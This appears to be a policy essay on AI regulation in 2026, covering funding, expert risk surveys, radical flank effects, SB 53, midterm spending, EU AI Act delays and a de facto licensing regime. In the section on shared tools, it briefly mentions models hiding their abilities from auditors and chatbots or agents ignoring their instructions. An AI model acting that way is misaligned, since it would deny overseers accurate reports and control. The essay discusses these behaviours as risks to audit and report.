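Money is easier to count than attention, but a large gift to one cause doesn't show that another lost anything. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, cites a gift of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, and argues that the case for existential risk is not yet strong enough to justify such interest. Vitalik Buterin, who made the gift in cryptocurrency, might never have given the money to a group working on other AI harms, such as biased hiring software.

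Funding for present harms has grown over the same period. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, received $570,000 over five years from the Ford Foundation in 2021. In August 2023, three months after leading scientists and executives published a widely reported statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Ford gave it $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The MacArthur Foundation and nine other foundations have since launched Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year programme covering work, democracy, education, security and the arts. Its first joint grants came to more than $18 million, including $10 million set aside for later applicants, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

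These funders might have given more if nobody had talked about extinction. The public argument about AI may also have made them notice the subject. The figures rule out a collapse in funding, but not a modest loss.

The trade-off is most likely in experts' time, but very little evidence exists on this. A computer scientist who studies deception by AI systems might otherwise have studied bias, or might have worked on making models more capable, as the staff Anthropic moved to alignment and security had done before. Many experts on discrimination are lawyers or social scientists, whom few alignment teams would hire. Researchers could check for a trade-off by tracking where people go when they leave AI ethics jobs and whether new doctoral students are choosing different subjects.

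The UK's AI Safety Institute is a better example for critics. The British government founded it in 2023 to study dangers such as chemical weapons and loss of control, but Meyer (2025) notes in Fortune that it also focused partly on misinformation and bias. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling through other programmes. A director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned".

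This looks like a real loss for work on bias, although Kyle said the new name only reflected what the institute had always done. It doesn't fit the critics' explanation so well, because the institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which covers fraud and child sexual abuse, both present harms. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw the change as a turn towards defence and national security. The timing supports that view, since US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris days earlier that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities and not its safety.

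In the United States, the same shift in government priorities toward competition hurt both groups. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025) describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists working with its own safety institute. NIST told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" instead. The administration then removed "safety" from the institute's name. If warnings about catastrophe had been drawing official support away from fairness, safety should have gained when fairness lost, but both lost support.

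So the claim about money has little support so far, and the claim about expert time is mostly untested. Official bodies sometimes drop present harms from their agendas, but in both cases national security and competition explain the change better than fear of extinction does.

### What experts would put first

How to divide attention among AI risks depends on which ones matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

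The experts rated severity from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance of a catastrophe, which the researchers defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. The table gives the five most severe risks. Its last column is for a scenario in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of a catastrophe by 2030 | With practical precautions |
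|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 10% or less |

The scores are almost tied, and the list mixes present harms, such as false information, with possible future ones, such as an AI-designed weapon that kills a million people. Two other familiar problems, environmental harm and inequality with unemployment, also had a chance of catastrophe above 10% even with precautions. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

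The percentages are probably too high. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, which they may find especially worrying, and people who expect disasters may be more willing to answer such a survey. A loss of $100 billion is also far smaller than extinction, so the ranking doesn't show whether extinction deserves the attention it gets. The researchers also didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce. A smaller risk with an easy remedy may deserve a legislator's time before a larger one that nobody knows how to prevent.

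### When one concern helps another

Many of the same tools work against both kinds of harm. Outside audits revealed bias in facial recognition, and an article in TIME argues that they could also catch systems escaping human control. State lawmakers have begun to use audits for both. The Illinois frontier bill requires yearly outside audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Two California bills would require independent audits of companion chatbots' safety for children (Steptoe, 2026). An auditor who checks for harm to children may not know how to detect a model that is hiding its abilities, but both kinds of auditor need access to company records and protection from company pressure.

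Incident reports can be shared in the same way. A chatbot that ignores its instructions while talking to a teenager may have the same fault as an agent that ignores its instructions on a company's network, and an office that received both reports would be more likely to notice. Liability is harder to share, because a court can make a company pay for a fraud or a death, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

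Fixing present systems can also lower catastrophic risk directly. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that if AI controlled nuclear weapons, a flawed and not very intelligent system would be more likely to cause a disaster than a superintelligent one. Saeri and colleagues write that safeguards built into a model, such as filters and protection against theft, can reduce many risks at once. These safeguards do much less to reduce unemployment or concentrated power, which depend on who owns the technology.

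In politics, too, concern about one AI risk can help efforts to address another. Concern for children was a major reason the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws in 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a shorter version of the ban, then abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and artists exposed to technology companies. Later that year, California and New York enacted frontier safety laws, aimed at catastrophic risks, that the ban could have blocked.

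People can support the same measure while disagreeing about the danger. According to the Office of Rep. Min, Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said of AI at a meeting of lawmakers, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted the federal government to put serious money into safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

Opponents can split such a coalition by giving one part of it what it wants. Trump's December order did this, whether or not he intended it, by leaving child safety laws alone and threatening other AI laws. Parents' groups then had less reason to fight for frontier laws or for rules against discrimination. One AI concern is more likely to hurt another this way than by competing for the public's sympathy. Members of a coalition could agree to reject any deal that protects only one of them, but a child safety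 group has a strong reason to accept a good law if it can get one now.

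## Political backlash and hurried lawmaking

Supporters of AI rules can also damage their own cause by asking for so much, or asking so offensively, that politicians avoid the whole subject. A fast push also leads legislators to make mistakes, and officials who have to act before a suitable law exists must improvise with powers that Congress created for something else.

### What radicals do to moderates

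The radical flank effect is the change in support for moderate reformers caused by more radical ones. Support may rise because the moderates seem more reasonable by comparison, or fall because people blame the moderates for what the radicals do. In real movements, it is hard to tell which has happened, because a group may turn radical when the moderates are already winning.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided that problem with two online experiments. In one, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups, and in the other, 1,656 people read about two climate groups. In each experiment, the second group was always the same moderate one, while the researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. For example, the first climate group wanted to end the use of fossil fuels either over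 15 years or within one year, and it either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

The table shows average support for the moderate group.

| Aims of the other group | Tactics of the other group | Animal rights (1 to 7) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.12 | 70.2 |
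| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, roughly half the average crowding-out effect in the carbon tax experiments. Radical aims had no reliable effect on that support. The results did not depend on participants' political party, and radical tactics did not reduce support for the wider cause.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by almost a full point out of seven, about four times what the moderates gained. Radical aims lowered the group's support by nearly two points.

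Participants read the two descriptions within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to notice, and nobody told them the two groups were secretly allies. Opponents of most movements try to convince the public that moderates and radicals are really the same people. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if opponents succeed.

Willer and Feinberg also ran six experiments with Chloe Kovacheff on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, with more worrying results. People identified less with a cause when they saw its protests as harmful or highly disruptive, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed 485 people a fake newspaper article about a British campaign for sustainable catering, and 455 people a fake article about American protests against fracking.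 A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British campaign, but in the American one it only lowered support for the radicals.

Outside the laboratory, the political scientist Omar Wasow estimated in 2020 that violent protests in the 1960s moved nearby white voters towards the Republicans, probably by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. A moderate group can therefore become more popular while its cause loses votes, and votes matter more for passing a law.

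### A bill to ban superintelligence and a suit to stop its development

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

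Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that industry and government figures were already calling for a pause on the most advanced development, so the bill was less unusual than it would have been a year earlier.

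Introducing a bill is a very conventional tactic, so the ban combines a radical aim with moderate tactics. In both experiments, support for the moderate group was slightly higher alongside a group with that combination than alongside a wholly moderate one, but chance could explain the difference. Supporters of milder bills therefore have little reason to expect the ban to hurt or help them.

Unlike survey participants, legislators bargain, and a demand for a ban might make compulsory testing look like a sensible compromise. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan are sponsoring a milder House bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's colleagues may find it easier to vote for if they can tell alarmed constituents that they rejected Sanders's ban, or harder if opponents describe every safety rule as a first step towards that ban. Nobody has yet shown that either has happened. By November,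 Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Its aim is fairly close to what Amodei wants speed limits to achieve.

The bill's wording is a more immediate problem. It covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower standard than beating the best experts at virtually everything. Today's models already write most of the code at major AI companies, and a prosecutor could argue that they meet the bill's standard. The magazine Reason made this complaint in a November article headlined *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Changing a few words would fix the definition, but until then the bill gives people who would support a ban on real superintelligence a good reason to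 vote no.

The suit seeking to halt frontier development is more confrontational. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

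That argument could discourage candour. If a chief executive's warning becomes evidence against the company, its lawyers will advise saying less, and the public will learn less about the risks. Transparency laws limit this effect because they require some disclosures whatever the lawyers prefer. The suit could also reveal internal documents. But a court could dismiss it on many grounds, and companies could present an early dismissal as a judgement that their work is safe, even if the judge ruled only on procedure.

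Neither the bill nor the suit resembles the tactics that produced the flank effect. Some members of a small group called Stop AI have come closer to those tactics by blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Moderate groups might benefit slightly from the contrast if they keep their distance from Stop AI, but an act of violence would probably hurt all of them.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California offers the best test so far of whether an ambitious AI bill helps or hurts a modest one. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He weakened it that summer, and both houses passed it by large majorities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

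Newsom also asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on what the state should do instead. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, along those lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Developers must follow it and publish a redacted copy | Developers must follow it and publish it |
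| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million |

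SB 1047 probably helped SB 53 pass. After vetoing a popular bill, Newsom had a political reason to sign something, and the experts he appointed gave him a version he could defend. Companies could also compare SB 53 with a bill they liked less. OpenAI and Meta had opposed SB 1047, but both spoke fairly well of SB 53 once it was law. Anthropic, whose support for SB 1047 had been lukewarm, endorsed SB 53 before the final vote.

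But the companies may have had other reasons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic favored transparency laws because nobody yet knew how to test for the worst risks, and a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. If so, companies might have accepted a bill like SB 53 in 2024 if Wiener had started with one.

The fight over SB 1047 also led the industry to organise. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants light regulation and a national law overriding state laws. SB 1047 cannot be the only cause, since many states were considering AI bills by then, but it was the first bill to frighten the whole industry.

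An example with invented figures shows when trying for the strong law first is worthwhile. Suppose the strong law gives two units of protection a year and the weak one gives one, either would matter for five years, and campaigners are certain to get the weak law, either now or a year later if the governor refuses the strong one. Taking the weak law now gives five units. Trying for the strong law gives ten if the governor signs and four if he refuses, so it is better on average if the chance of a signature is above one in six. If a refusal would also halve the chance of getting the weak law afterwards, the threshold rises to three in eight. If a refusal does no such damage but the laws will matter for only two years, the threshold is one in three.

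Wiener's first attempt looks reasonable by this test, since few people in mid-2024 would have put the chance of a signature below one in six. Still, the law that eventually passed, SB 53, was much weaker than what he had first asked for, and it may have held back other states. New York's legislature passed a stronger law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53.

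### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them, as Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. It began with around $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, which means much of the "pro-safety" money also came from the industry.

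Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated Bores without changing the district's position on AI. The $8 million spent against him might still discourage other state legislators from sponsoring safety bills.

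The industry did badly in the November general election. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists three competitive races that Leading the Future entered and lost. The most expensive was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where the Democrat had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Days before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described industry groups changing tactics in response to hostility from voters in both parties. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that the industry's groups had failed while pro-safety groups "won big", and that members of Congress would now fear the industry less.

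The election results support only part of that conclusion. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and all three of Leading the Future's losing candidates in competitive races were Republicans. Public First backed candidates from both parties, so its results offer a rough way to separate its influence from the national swing. All four Democrats Gage names won, including Scott Wiener, who is going to Congress. Of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If support for AI safety had been decisive, more of the Republicans should have won.

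Two other groups attack candidates close to the AI industry, and all 11 of their general election targets lost. Most were also Republicans, but a swing to the Democrats cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles.

Money doesn't explain the pattern well either. According to Gage, pro-safety groups of all kinds spent $44.4 million and the industry's side $27.9 million, so the industry lost while spending less. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question didn't separate worries about electricity bills from worries about superintelligence, and Hashim himself thinks AI decided few votes outside local races.

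The midterms weaken the claim that voters punish supporters of a hard push for AI rules, but they do not show that voters rewarded those supporters much. The change in control of Congress probably matters more than either effect. Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. On the morning after the vote, he thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and up to 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, so the law would still be a long way off without Trump's agreement.

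Such a majority also risks passing a law that the next Republican Congress repeals. It would have less need to compromise, and if it expected to lose seats at the next election, it would have a reason to legislate quickly.

### Rules that come too early or too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Likewise, rules are easiest to pass before an industry is rich enough to resist them, but that is also when legislators are most likely to regulate the wrong thing.

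Amodei thinks this dilemma justified modest laws in 2023 and 2024 but no longer does, because the risks are now clear enough to test for. He wants compulsory testing of powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only because of those four risks, and he wants companies protected against political favouritism.

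The European Union's AI Act shows how an early law can go wrong even when its drafters take their time. The European Commission's 2021 proposal, written before ChatGPT existed, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Governments and the European Parliament added one during negotiations, and the Act became law in 2024.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, depend on technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

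By then the EU had postponed the rules. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
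| High-risk AI inside products that other EU laws regulate | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The delay mainly affected people who face automated decisions now, and it left unchanged the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI. Companies that had bet on a postponement saved money, and preparing on time brought no benefit, so the new dates will be less believable.

Critics disagree about what the mistake was. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the delay gave the EU more time without fixing this. If she is right, the same argument will return in late 2027. But if the main problem was the missing standards, the delay may be enough. Either way, hasty drafting is a poor explanation, because the EU spent three years writing the Act. Its legislators set compliance dates for companies without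 making sure that the standards bodies could meet their own deadlines.

The ban that Sanders and Casar propose has a similar weakness. It would pause advanced AI until a new department was running and had written clear rules. If that department worked as slowly as Europe's standards bodies, the pause could last for years, which some supporters would welcome. A hostile administration could also end the pause within weeks by issuing empty rules.

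### How a voluntary framework became a licence

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any licensing requirement. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking, in which agencies publish draft rules and answer to the courts.

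Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something other companies may do without one. The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models without a licence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter.

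The Commerce Department ended the export controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), and Fable 5 was back online by the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

No law had changed, but every developer had seen the government take a leading product off the market overnight. That gave them a strong reason to ask permission before their next release, whatever the order calls the process. By 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, described the outcome as an involuntary licensing system.

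In October, Conner (2026) also called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by his employer, the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. The description is more convincing because analysts on the left and the right agree on it.

A licensing system might be a good idea, and Amodei's proposal includes something similar. But the administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and never published it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. Companies cannot check whether they are treated the same as their rivals, and voters have no way to judge the tests. Some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden's approach to regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House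 AI Policies* (2026).

In the government's defence, officials believed they faced an urgent security problem, and writing a normal rule would have taken months. They also lifted the controls within three weeks. The evidence behind the decision is secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it was necessary.

### Would waiting have produced better rules?

In June 2026, officials who wanted to control an AI model had to stretch export law to do it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, that law is a strained fit for what the Commerce Department did. Opponents of hurried rules often compare them with careful ones that might be written later, but the government had no careful rule to use in June, partly because it had dropped one. The Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme would have created a legal category for the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration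 rescinded it in May 2025.

This supports the argument for preparing early, which advocates of an off switch and of "radical optionality" also make. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the June ban on foreign users "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Without a statute, the government will probably handle the next emergency the same way.

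Delay also leaves people exposed. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. Amodei fears that even the measures governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology.

Another invented example shows how to weigh this against the risk of a bad law. Suppose AI carries a 4% risk of disaster each year. A well-made law would halve that risk, and a badly made one would leave it unchanged. A law written now has a 50% chance of being well made, and one written next year has an 80% chance. The table adds up the risk each choice removes.

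| Choice | Over two years | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Law now, never revised | 2 points | 3 points |
| Law next year | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Law now, rewritten next year | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |

Waiting is slightly better than passing an unchangeable law now if there are three years to protect, and worse if there are only two. Passing a law now and rewriting it later is best in both cases. With three years to protect, passing a law now beats waiting as long as the chance that legislators will rewrite it is above one in six. Waiting would compare better if a bad law did harm of its own, for instance by driving careful developers abroad or using up public patience.

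### Do expiry dates, reviews and triggers work?

The case for acting early therefore depends on whether governments correct their mistakes. They have several devices for this, with a mixed record.

An expiry date forces a new vote. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, with 16 of its surveillance powers set to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 the US Congress made 14 of them permanent. The expiry date was more effective in 2015, when one of the remaining powers was about to lapse. Edward Snowden had revealed two years earlier that the government was using that power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the programme. Expiry dates seem to help most when people have learned something new that embarrasses the rule's defenders.

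An expiry date can also remove a rule its supporters still want. Congress limited its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic rifles to ten years, partly because the limit helped win votes. The ban lapsed in 2004, and Congress has never restored it. A frontier safety law with a similar clause could disappear just as AI became most dangerous, if the industry's allies were in power that year. Routine use of expiry dates also tires legislators. From 1976, about 36 American states adopted laws that periodically abolished agencies unless legislators renewed them, and about a third of those states later repealed or suspended the system.

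A review clause leaves the rule in force while people reconsider it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a good example. It first required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. Its members agreed to review the limits regularly in light of new science, and a two-thirds majority could tighten them for everyone without a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of those chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved the date to 1996. But the members could agree on how to measure ozone, and chemical companies had found substitutes to sell, whereas AI companies have no comparable substitute for a more capable model.

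The AI Act contains a small version of this device. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. This would help if better methods made smaller models dangerous, but it would not have helped with the missing standards.

A pre-agreed trigger brings a rule into force when some event occurs. American stock exchanges halt trading automatically if the market falls by 7% in a day, a system that grew out of the crash of 1987. It stopped trading four times in March 2020, without anyone having to argue about whether the fall was serious. In 2011, Congress set a trigger for spending cuts, which would begin automatically unless a committee agreed on a better way to reduce the deficit. The committee failed, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress relaxed them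 that year and several times afterwards.

A trigger is most reliable when everyone can see that the event has happened and the people it binds cannot easily cancel it. A confirmed break-in to a government network by a company's AI agent would meet the first condition better than a threshold for automated research, because companies could dispute whether the threshold had been reached. The EU also considered a trigger for its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting them a fixed time after the standards were ready, with a final date in case that never happened. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the dates could again pass before the standards are finished.

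Whether a rule gets a review date or an expiry date should depend on the kind of rule. A basic safety requirement needs a review date, so that it stays in force if Congress does nothing. An emergency power over a single company needs a short expiry date, because officials have little reason to give it up. A statute could let the government suspend a model for 14 days on secret evidence, after which the government would have to convince a judge or lift the suspension. In June, that deadline would have fallen on the 26th.
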